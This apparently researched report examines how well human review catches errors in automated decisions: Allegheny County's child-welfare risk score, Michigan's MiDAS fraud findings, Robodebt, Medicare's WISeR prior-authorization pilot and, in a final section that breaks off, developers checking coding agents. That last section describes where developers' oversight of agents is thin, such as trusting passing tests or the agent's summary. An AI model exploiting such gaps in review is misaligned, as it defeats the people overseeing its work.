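In another set of interviews, Kawakami and colleagues found that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required, even though they were formally allowed to disagree. They did not know which data the score used, and some reran the tool with slightly different information to work it out. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) reports these findings in its own research review, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

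The 2021 interviews took place years after the fault, when staff were using a later version of the tool. The interviewers also showed staff figures on racial gaps before asking them for explanations, so some answers may be theories formed on the spot. Since everyone in the county worked under roughly the same conditions, nobody can tell how well review would have worked without one of those conditions.

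Staff elsewhere describe similar reasoning. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle and rarely changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with the tool, they said it relied too much on the past and lacked context. They may have been right, but people can also use such reasons to defend a decision they have already made.

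### A trial that measured harm to children

None of this research shows whether children were safer. A Stanford evaluation, which the county summarises in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (Allegheny County DHS, 2023), found fewer repeat reports and fewer removals from home after launch. But it compared different years, and the later period included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Fewer reports can also mean that fewer people noticed harm.

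*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool, involving 4,681 children in Larimer County, Colorado, from November 2020 to March 2022. The teams that decided whom to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 for about half of the households, chosen at random. For the rest, the same screen showed no score. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

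The score estimated the chance that a child would be removed to foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the family's past contact with child welfare and did not use the current allegation. Teams of about five people heard the allegation, looked up the records, consulted the score and talked until they agreed. They could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

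To measure harm independently of the agency's decisions, the researchers used statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. They built one index from six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, including visits for injuries, drug exposure and avoidable emergencies.

Access to the score reduced this index by 0.05 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though this result on its own was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). The share of children with the most extreme harm scores fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, but the researchers had not planned this comparison. They had chosen the six kinds of visit beforehand, but not how to combine them into the index.

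The index is also an indirect measure, since children get injured for many reasons. Visits that doctors explicitly recorded as maltreatment were too rare to show a clear effect. The trial is still much better evidence about harm than a count of overrides. The study belongs to a research programme led by two of the people behind the Allegheny tool, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

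### Using a score without following it

Teams with the score did not investigate more families, or high-scoring children more often, than teams without it. They would seem to have ignored the score if judged by how closely their decisions matched it.

But teams with the score chose different children to investigate. They found injuries in about 11% of those children, compared with 6% for teams without the score. The children they decided not to investigate also later suffered slightly less harm, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising lower-risk cases, although this result was only marginally significant.

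Grimon and Mills think that the score gave staff a quick summary of a family's history, which let them focus more on what had changed. Notes from the meetings support this explanation. Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings and custody, and for children with higher scores they more often used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The reduction in harm was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where staff recorded uncertainty in the notes. The researchers can't rule out that any prompt to think about family history would have had the same effect.

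People made the decisions in both groups, so the trial tested whether a score helps them, not whether they improve on software deciding alone. Colorado law did not allow a third group in which the algorithm decided, and the researchers instead estimated its results using those of families without a score. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, staff with the score did about as well or slightly better, but the difference was not significant. The evidence for human review is therefore weaker than the evidence for giving staff the score.

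### The tool today

Allegheny County still uses its tool, according to its DHS web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Later versions predict only removal from home. Under the rules in the county's 2024 research review, the default is to investigate if the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, and not to investigate if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they regularly do.

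The low-score default was introduced with the second version of the tool in November 2018. The studies of the fault covered an earlier period, when staff who saw a misleadingly low score could recommend an investigation without overturning a default. Staff corrected low scores far better than high ones during that period, but nobody has shown that they would correct low scores equally well under the new rule.

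## Michigan's unemployment fraud system with and without staff review

Michigan's computer system issued fraud findings against tens of thousands of unemployed people without staff involvement, unlike in Allegheny County, where a person made every decision. Staff played some part in thousands of similar Michigan cases. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed both groups of cases and published how many findings it had reversed.

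Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. According to *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018), the agency wanted to pay only people who were entitled to benefits, handle claims faster and cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. The number of people suspected of fraud soon grew fivefold.

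### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

MiDAS searched claimants' records for discrepancies, such as an employer reporting wages for weeks in which someone claimed benefits, or saying that the person had quit. The search covered six years of claims, so some of the people it flagged had long since stopped receiving benefits.

MiDAS then issued a multiple-choice questionnaire. According to *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper, and the software classified those who missed the deadline as having deliberately misled the agency.

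Answering was not much safer, because certain options led to a fraud finding even if the claimant indicated that the false information was unintentional. The innocent-looking option "I needed the money" could lead to an accusation, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well*.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. It followed "logic trees", fixed sequences of rules that the agency had written. Claimants had to repay the benefits and faced a penalty of up to four times that amount. They had 30 days to appeal. If they did not, MiDAS sent a demand for the money with interest and intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

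### One claimant's case

Khadija Cole received benefits from March to June 2014 and had chosen to get the agency's messages by email. The agency later found a mismatch between her claims and her wages from April to June. An employee opened a case, and on 12 February 2015 MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. Cole did not reply, and says she never received the questionnaire or any email about it.

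On 26 February, two weeks later, MiDAS found that she had committed fraud. It moved the case from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. The notice listed her wages as $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, which suggests that the software had divided her quarterly pay evenly.

Income spreading, which divides a quarter's wages evenly across its 13 weeks, can make an honest claim look false. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. Income spreading assigns $500 to every week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming benefits.

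The agency demanded that Cole repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824. She says she first learned of the debt from a letter in the summer of 2016, and she filed for bankruptcy that October. In March 2017, during the bankruptcy, she signed a settlement admitting fraud. The admission makes it hard to say whether the MiDAS fraud finding was wrong, but the system produced it without any evidence of her intent.

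### Error rates with and without staff

In 2016 the agency reviewed 22,427 of the cases that MiDAS had decided without staff involvement and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93% (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). It then reviewed the remaining cases, including those with some staff involvement. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count for these, and its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures for both groups.

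| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, interim count | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Some staff involvement, final count | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 44% is therefore the agency's own final figure. The drop from 93% to 85% is probably due to the added cases. If the final count included every case from the first review, the agency reversed about 74% of the other 17,768 findings.

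A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversed cases, the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but not pay the penalty.

Reversals were about half as common in the cases with staff involvement, but cases were not assigned to staff at random. MiDAS started all of them and referred some to an investigator, and the evidence of fraud may already have been stronger in those. The distinction between the groups is also unclear. In Cole's case, for example, an employee opened the file but the software made the decision.

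The figures also leave out the people whom staff cleared, because the agency reviewed only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty. They therefore can't be used to work out what share of MiDAS's mistakes staff caught. Suppose MiDAS flagged 100 people, 85 of them wrongly, and staff cleared 73 of those 85. The 12 remaining mistakes would make up 44% of the 27 fraud findings left, and staff would have caught 86% of the mistakes. But if MiDAS had flagged 100 people, only 44 of them wrongly, and staff had cleared nobody, the reversal rate would also be 44%, even though staff would have caught no mistakes.

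Whatever the catch rate was, almost 10,000 wrong fraud findings got past the staff.

### Why staff involvement left so many errors

The agency's interim count gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement.

| Reason for the reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
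| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeal body had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Only the cases without an overpayment look like errors that someone could have caught by reading the file. In another 15%, a phone call might have been enough. The largest group comes from a rule error, and checking that someone had applied the rule correctly would not have exposed it. (The agency's later statement that most reversals involved a genuine overpayment is hard to square with this breakdown, though it covers more cases.)

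Staff who decided cases used the same logic trees as MiDAS, including the one that treated a failure to respond as fraud. Michelle Davison's file shows employees' names beside almost every step. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an address in Flint where she says she no longer lived, and the agency's first notice came back undeliverable. She gave the agency a new address in December 2014, but nobody resent the questionnaire. In January 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud, and it later intercepted her tax refund. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

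A person handling that file could have seen the returned letter and the new address, but under the agency's rules an unanswered questionnaire was enough for a finding of fraud.

CSG Government Solutions, which advised the agency on the project, recommended changing a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. It proposed that MiDAS suggest decisions for examiners to review rather than make them automatically. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval whenever they disagreed with the software, which would have made disagreeing more work than agreeing.

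### Notices that people could not answer

Claimants knew things that MiDAS and the staff did not, such as which weeks they had worked. A clear notice could have brought this information out, but the questionnaire did not explain why the agency suspected them. CSG had advised the agency to state how much money was at stake and to say that claimants had to answer. The agency's new form did neither, and it did not warn claimants that silence would lead to a fraud finding.

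In an earlier opinion in the same lawsuit, the district court noted that the system sometimes sent questionnaires to dormant online accounts or failed to send them at all, so some people had no chance to read them.

In April 2016, Michigan's Auditor General found that the state's unemployment agency needed to gather more information before accusing people of fraud and to explain its accusations better, the broadcaster FOX 17 reported. Auditors wanted the agency to give claimants "the facts and rationale", as quoted in The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*. Many of the accused never received any notice, according to Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* (2016).

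Some claimants were partly responsible for missing their notices. Patti Jo Cahoo, another of the five who sued, admitted deleting the agency's emails and ignoring letters in her online account because she was no longer seeking benefits. But an agency that reopens old claims should expect former claimants to miss notices, since they have little reason to keep checking their accounts.

The courts disagreed about how much the poor notices mattered. In 2021, the district court held that the questionnaires did not adequately inform people of the accusation. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit pointed out that the four remaining claimants had been able to appeal before the state took any money. It ruled that two supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that such forms were unlawful. It did not decide whether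 the forms violated the claimants' rights, so the auditors' findings are better evidence of how well the notices worked.

### What appeals revealed

State auditors reported in February 2016 that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings appealed to them, and had reversed, dismissed, changed or sent back the rest (FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, 2016). The agency's first review reversed 93% of findings that nobody had appealed, which suggests that these were no sounder, even though people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

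Appeals were therefore a good sign of how often MiDAS was wrong, but they corrected few cases. Of nearly 68,000 fraud cases from the period, appeals resolved 4,955, or about 7%. Claimants who appealed joined a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases of all kinds in April 2015.

Judges also found that some errors arose because the agency had lost or corrupted records when it moved them from the old mainframe, according to a Detroit Free Press investigation that Government Technology republished as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had truthfully reported quitting his job, and the agency had denied him benefits for that reason. MiDAS then issued a fraud finding against him, which a judge threw out on 29 April 2014, blaming a glitch in the new system. In another case, MiDAS could not read a form that the claimant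 had faxed.

The agency let MiDAS keep deciding cases without staff review for more than 15 months after the Kester ruling. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that his recommendations against the logic trees for fraud went "unheeded". The agency had a financial reason to leave the system on. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. This doesn't prove that money influenced the decision.

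Correction took much longer. The agency finished its review in August 2017 and said it was refunding 20.8 million dollars. The state fought a separate lawsuit for damages until July 2022, when the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the suit could go ahead (Michigan Public, 2022). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that a court approved a settlement of 20 million dollars for about 3,000 people in January 2024. By then, people accused of fraud through MiDAS had lost homes and cars, gone bankrupt and failed credit checks. The agency was still collecting forms from claimants in August 2024, according to its notice *Deadline is Monday to return forms in lawsuit against UIA* (2024).

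### Staff-only decisions and their cost

In August 2015 the agency stopped MiDAS from deciding fraud cases. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, testified that staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. In September the US Department of Labor warned the agency that an automated system may not make such decisions, though Moffett-Massey disputed that federal rules prohibited this. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

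Trained staff now had to investigate and decide every case, contacting the claimant or employer if they needed more information, as the agency explained in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The agency's review covered only cases from before the change, so it is unclear whether the staff's decisions were much better.

John Philo, a lawyer for accused claimants, said in May 2016 that the agency was still automating its decisions. He said that in dozens of hearings, the employee who had signed the fraud finding could not give a basis for it. Philo had an interest in the dispute, and his clients were not a random sample. But his account is what one would expect if staff were approving the software's findings without investigating, as doctors who sign off on health insurance denials are also suspected of doing.

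A court settlement in early 2017 also committed the agency to send fraud notices by post as well as email, obtain wage records showing pay by week, and suspend collection during appeals (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The weekly records may have mattered more than staff review, because they removed the need to average wages.

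While MiDAS decided cases without staff review, the agency issued about 3,000 fraud findings a month. If an investigator needed two hours to review each one, the work would occupy about 40 full-time employees. That is a tenth of the jobs the agency had hoped to cut, though a sudden rise in claims could require many more reviewers.

Claims rose with the pandemic in 2020, and a backlog built up. Experts interviewed for Michigan Public's *Experts say Michigan's unemployment claims computer system causing backlogs* (2020) blamed the software. Manual fraud decisions may have added to the delay, but by how much is unknown. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told state auditors that in most programmes MiDAS could stop payments when the agency received conflicting information, so delay can itself harm claimants.

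### Robodebt and the limits of checking cases

Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averaging, spreading a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over two-week periods. Recipients then had to prove that they did not owe the money. Charette reported in 2018 that more than 20% of the debt letters were wrong or greatly overstated the debt, yet the government insisted that the system was working as intended.

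In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that using averages in this way was unlawful. An employee checking a Robodebt notice could have confirmed that the tax figure was correct, that the software had divided it correctly and that the debt followed from the rule, and the notice would still have been unlawful. To stop it, the employee would have had to reject the rule itself, and do so again for every other notice based on it.

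Michigan's reviewers reversed thousands of findings based on averaged wages, but only after the US Department of Labor disallowed averaging. From then on, they reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied wage figures for each week.

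## Clinician sign-off on AI-assisted denials in Medicare

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 or over and people with disabilities, is testing a rule that lets software help assess requests for treatment but requires a clinician to review every refusal. Michigan eventually adopted a similar rule for fraud findings. Unlike Michigan's staff, the clinicians reviewing Medicare requests work for companies that earn money when Medicare does not pay.

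The pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run until the end of 2031. It introduces prior authorization, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. Private insurers do this routinely, including those that run Medicare Advantage plans, but traditional Medicare has rarely done so. The new rules apply to treatments from 15 January 2026, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare.

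### How a contractor decides a request

The pilot covers 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators, some neck and knee surgery, and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. It leaves out emergency care. About 207,500 people in the six states had at least one of the treatments in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

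Each state has one contractor, a private technology company. If it approves a request, Medicare will generally pay the claim. If it refuses and the doctor treats the patient anyway, Medicare denies the claim, and that denial can be appealed. A doctor can also skip the request, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, according to a Senate record on congress.wiki (2026). In either case, the appeal comes after the treatment, so a patient who forgoes treatment because they can't risk the bill may never have a denied claim to appeal.

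Outsiders know little about the contractors' AI. The fullest description comes from a Medical Economics interview, *'AI is never used to deny care'* (2026), with Brian Covino, chief medical officer of Cohere Health, the Texas contractor. He was describing the company's work for insurers in general. Cohere's software searches the medical records that a doctor's office uploads for the evidence that the insurer's policy requires. If an MRI scan is missing, for example, the software immediately prompts the office for it. Covino says 85% to 90% of requests are complete and appropriate, and doctors can get approval for these within about a minute. Other requests go to review.

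Contractors must employ qualified clinicians to carry out medical reviews and validate decisions, as the lawyers Homchick and Forsyth (2025) explain. CMS says these clinicians follow "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures" (quoted in The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review*, 2026).

The rule covers only refusals, so it can protect patients from a wrong refusal but won't stop the software from approving a useless treatment. That is reasonable if the main worry is that people will go without care they need. It also means reviewers mainly see requests the software has already failed to approve, which may make them expect to find something wrong.

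### What a contractor earns from a refusal

Medicare pays each contractor a share of the spending its denials prevent. The share can be up to 20%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. By contrast, the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims receive payment for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

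Medicare has added two financial safeguards. Contractors lose part of their pay if they score poorly on speed and accuracy, and they earn nothing from refusals overturned on appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first large release. According to EFF, a data-reporting guide for contractors in that release shows that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%.

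The other safeguard depends on people appealing, and in Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appeal only about one refusal in nine, according to a separate KFF analysis. Plans overturned 81% of appealed refusals in 2024, the magazine POZ reports. The share of all refusals that were wrong is probably lower, since appeals attract the stronger cases, as in Michigan, and people may add new evidence. But many people who could have won probably never appealed.

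A calculation with invented prices shows how weak these safeguards could be. Suppose a contractor receives 1,000 requests for a $1,000 treatment and gets 10% of the savings, or $100 per refusal. If it correctly refuses 150 requests, it earns $15,000. Now suppose it also wrongly refuses 50 others. If people appeal and win at the Medicare Advantage rates, about 5 of those 50 refusals are overturned, and the contractor is paid $19,500 for the remaining 195. Even after the maximum 10% deduction for poor quality, it keeps $17,550, which is 17% more than it would have earned by deciding correctly.

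The calculation leaves out some risks to the contractor. The contractor earns nothing if the doctor successfully resubmits the request, and Medicare audits decisions and can expel a company from the pilot. The threat of expulsion may matter more than the deductions, since the company could lose years of income. But the threat works only if the audits find wrong refusals that nobody has appealed.

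KFF Health News reports that CMS has said contractors may not have pay arrangements tied to their denial rates. Critics reply that the companies still benefit when patients receive less care. Paying contractors from averted spending differs only slightly from tying their pay to denial rates, because a contractor paid this way will usually earn more if it denies more care.

### The Texas figures

In Texas, Cohere approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after "physician review". PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* cites these figures from Washington Post Intelligence, a research service of the newspaper. About 58% of the requests that Cohere initially refused (22 of every 38) were therefore approved later.

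The 58% does not show what share of the AI's errors doctors caught. The review took place at Cohere, so it was neither an appeal nor an independent check. The 38 requests also may not have been refusals in the usual sense. If Cohere's software never denies care, as Covino says, it had probably passed some of them on to the physicians, who made the first real decision.

Missing paperwork also makes the figure harder to interpret. Covino says a significant share of prior authorization denials happen because the insurer lacks information. A physician who approves a request after a missing scan arrives has not corrected a software mistake.

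Even if every change corrected an error, the share of errors the physicians caught would depend on how many of the 38 requests met Medicare's rules. If 24 did, the physicians caught 22 of the 24 errors, or 92%. If 36 did, they caught only 61%, and 14 people were wrongly refused. Nobody has published an independent check of the 16 requests that were still denied.

The pilot's final approval rate is lower than that of Medicare Advantage plans, which fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. This is weak evidence of wrong refusals, because the pilot covers treatments that Medicare considered prone to overuse. Abe Sutton, who heads the CMS centre that runs the pilot, expected some difference at the start. Covino expects approvals to rise as doctors learn which documents to send.

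### Denials signed in seconds

A doctor's signature on a refusal does not guarantee that the doctor read the file. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the conditions for which Cigna would pay for the test or procedure, and doctors could sign the mismatches in batches.

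Cigna disputed the report, saying that the software was a simple code-matching tool, not AI, and that nobody went without care because it checked claims after treatment. But patients could still be left with the bill. The speed is also a problem with any kind of software, because a doctor cannot open a medical record in 1.2 seconds, let alone find a reason to disagree.

The same could happen under any rule that requires a clinician's review but doesn't specify what the clinician must read. The Dispute Index lists reviewers' time and authority to override the software among EFF's concerns about WISeR. Publishing each contractor's review times would be an easy partial check. A very short time would show that a review was a formality, although a long one would not prove that it was careful.

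### Refusals by contractor

The records released to EFF show that two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more requests than it approved.

Virtix told The Spokesman-Review that a board-certified physician takes part in every refusal, and that a request can fail because documents are missing. Doctors can resubmit the request or discuss it with a Virtix physician. Resubmission may inflate the count of refusals. If each attempt counts separately, a patient who succeeds on the third try adds two refusals and one approval. But the patient has still had to wait, and the clinic has had to do the paperwork three times.

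Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, reported a much higher approval rate of about 80% in a presentation with the Ohio State Medical Association. It had logged 45,000 cases since May. It dismissed about 22% of them, for example because the treatment was not in the pilot, and was waiting for medical records for another 15%. The 80% presumably refers to the cases it had decided.

Comparable figures are not public for every state. Think Global Health asked Cohere and Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor, about refusals, and both referred the question to CMS.

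### Medicare's letters to the contractors

CMS itself found serious problems within weeks of the launch. EFF obtained CMS's letters to four of the six contractors and published them in October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*). The table draws on Hanson's Newsweek report, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*.

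| Contractor | What CMS found | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the agreed three | Took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the released records |
| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients, and possibly no adequate process for complaints | Blamed a late start and technical faults that it said did not affect clinical review |
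| Virtix (Washington) | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |

CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that the software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS had refused to delay the start, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the system was ready.

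The letters are good evidence that CMS was watching its contractors, but they are less reassuring about clinician review. Even if a clinician examined every case behind Virtix's blank letters, a doctor who received one would not know what evidence to add or what to dispute. The Michigan claimants who received unexplained fraud questionnaires had the same difficulty.

### Software, staffing and incentives

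Most of the documented faults have little to do with AI. They include problems that better clinical judgment would not have prevented, such as failed portals and unsent letters. PYMNTS reports another in Arizona, where doctors who had obtained approval then had their claims denied because a tracking number arrived days late.

Staff shortages probably caused some delays. Innovaccer said it had far more cases than it had projected and received 80 to 100 calls and messages every weekday, most of them about the status of a request. One request in the records went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS says contractors should reply within 72 hours. In their replies, the contractors mostly blame the rushed launch, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay a lack of clinicians caused.

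There is much less evidence about errors by the AI. EFF asked for any tests of the software's accuracy and bias, but after the first large release it said important questions about the systems remained unanswered. RISE's *New report* mentions an Arizona patient with severe back pain who received two "AI-generated denials" before getting relief. If Zyter followed the rules, a clinician had reviewed both denials, so the error could have come from the software, the clinician or missing records. Evidence that AI-aided review raises denial rates in general is also limited, according to the USC Schaeffer Center.

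The effect of incentives is equally hard to isolate. All six contractors share the same basic payment design, yet Virtix refused more than half of its requests and Innovaccer refused about a fifth, though these figures come from different months. The payment design can't explain the difference by itself, but it could be raising refusals at all six. Medicare could test for this effect by randomly assigning similar requests to reviewers paid from savings or reviewers paid a flat fee.

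### Delays and the fall in treatment

Clinician review cannot undo the harm a patient suffers while waiting for it. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drove two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every quarter. On one trip in February, he learned that he now needed approval first. He had to return about a month later and spent ten hours on the road for one injection.

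In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks. Ohio doctors wrote in feedback forms that patients were crying in pain while they waited. Hospitals and pain clinics lose income when Medicare refuses a treatment, so they have an interest in criticising the pilot. But CMS's own records also show that many decisions were late.

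The best evidence on how the pilot changed treatment is Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett's study, published in *JAMA* in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the pilot states with other states over the first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports the changes in use in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*.

| Treatment | Pilot states | Other states |
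|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other treatments in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
| Treatments planned for the pilot but not introduced | −2% | +5% |

Relative to other states, injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted treatments by about 20%. Both changes were statistically significant. The records include patients who are not on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

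Medicare postponed two treatments on the planned list, and their use did not change significantly in the pilot states. If something other than the pilot had reduced care there, use of these treatments should have fallen too. This evidence is not very strong, because the two treatments account for less than 1% of spending on the list, and a real change can be hard to detect in small numbers. Medicare also cut its prices for skin substitutes nationwide in January 2026, which could have reduced their use more in states such as Oklahoma, where spending on them was unusually high.

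Prior authorization probably caused much of the fall in injections, but the study can't show whether the patients who went without would have benefited from treatment. Suppose 1,000 people would have had an injection without prior authorization, and only 850 do with it. The other 150 might have gained nothing from an injection, or they might be in pain that one would have relieved. The number of injections falls by the same amount in both cases, and Neprash and Barnett do not claim to know which is closer to the truth.

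Some of the missing treatments may only have been delayed. The effect faded between the first and second quarters, possibly because delayed patients were getting their injections or because doctors had learned what the contractors wanted to see. In other cases, a doctor may have decided that a request wasn't worth the trouble, which would have left the contractor's clinicians with nothing to review.

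Independent doctors could check whether contractors refuse the right requests by judging a random sample of approved and refused ones without knowing the contractors' decisions. Researchers would also have to follow the patients, since a refusal can be correct under Medicare's rules and still leave a patient worse off.

### Medicare's defence and the pilot's future

CMS argues that traditional Medicare pays for too much care that does patients little good, and cites an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is waste. Refusing a useless operation also spares the patient its risks. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, amid reports of fraud. But KFF found that most of the increase came from higher prices, which prior authorization does not affect. The price cut will probably save far more than prior authorization.

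CMS also says that clinicians oversee all AI decisions, that it corrects contractors that perform badly, and that its coverage rules have not changed. It planned to begin exempting doctors from review in July if contractors approved at least 90% of their requests. The exemption would reduce delays for doctors who rarely request unjustified treatment and give reviewers more time for other doctors' requests.

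Congress has so far left the pilot in place. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before launching it. That finding allowed a vote on repeal, which the Senate rejected along party lines in July (Olsen 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). In June a House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled.

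The pilot was still running in early December 2026 under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December. Democrats, who led the attempt to repeal the pilot, take control of both chambers on 3 January. If it survives, CMS may add more companies, regions and treatments. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. For some patients who need these services, even the promised 72 hours could be too long.

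## Developers reviewing the work of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language, such as "add refunds to the billing page", then plans the work, edits the files, runs commands and tries to fix whatever fails. Unlike the staff who check Medicare requests or fraud findings, developers who use coding agents can test the output automatically and undo most changes.

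People can check a coding agent's work at two points. While the agent works, it may ask permission before it runs a command, and the developer approves or refuses. After the agent finishes, the developer or a colleague can review the change before merging it into the shared version of the program. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which shows every line added or removed.

### What developers read and what they skip

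*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers did not watch the developers work, so the study relies on the developers' own accounts.

Developers did most of their oversight before and after the agent ran. They wrote standing instructions, listed forbidden actions, agreed on a plan with the agent and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched the agent at work. How closely they read the finished code depended on its purpose. One developer approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

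Reading the code was slow because the developers had not written it. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Each time an agent fixed a fault, it might also alter something else, so the developer had to review the code again.

To save time, the developers relied on four rules of thumb:

- If the plan was good, the code probably follows it.
- If the tests pass, the code is correct.
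- A quick look at the output or the agent's summary will reveal any problems.
- When the programming language or subject is unfamiliar, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

The last rule is the most worrying, because it means developers check less where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the work is correct, but AI systems can make the same errors, as Yorke's set-ups did.

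Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Reading everything would cancel much of the time that the agent saves.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 developers, found similar habits. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, while 73% ran the code and looked at the output. Unit tests, which check small parts of a program automatically, were used by 27%. Nearly all had at least once accepted AI code that turned out to have a subtle bug, though most developers have probably done the same with colleagues' code.

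### Confidence and silent defects

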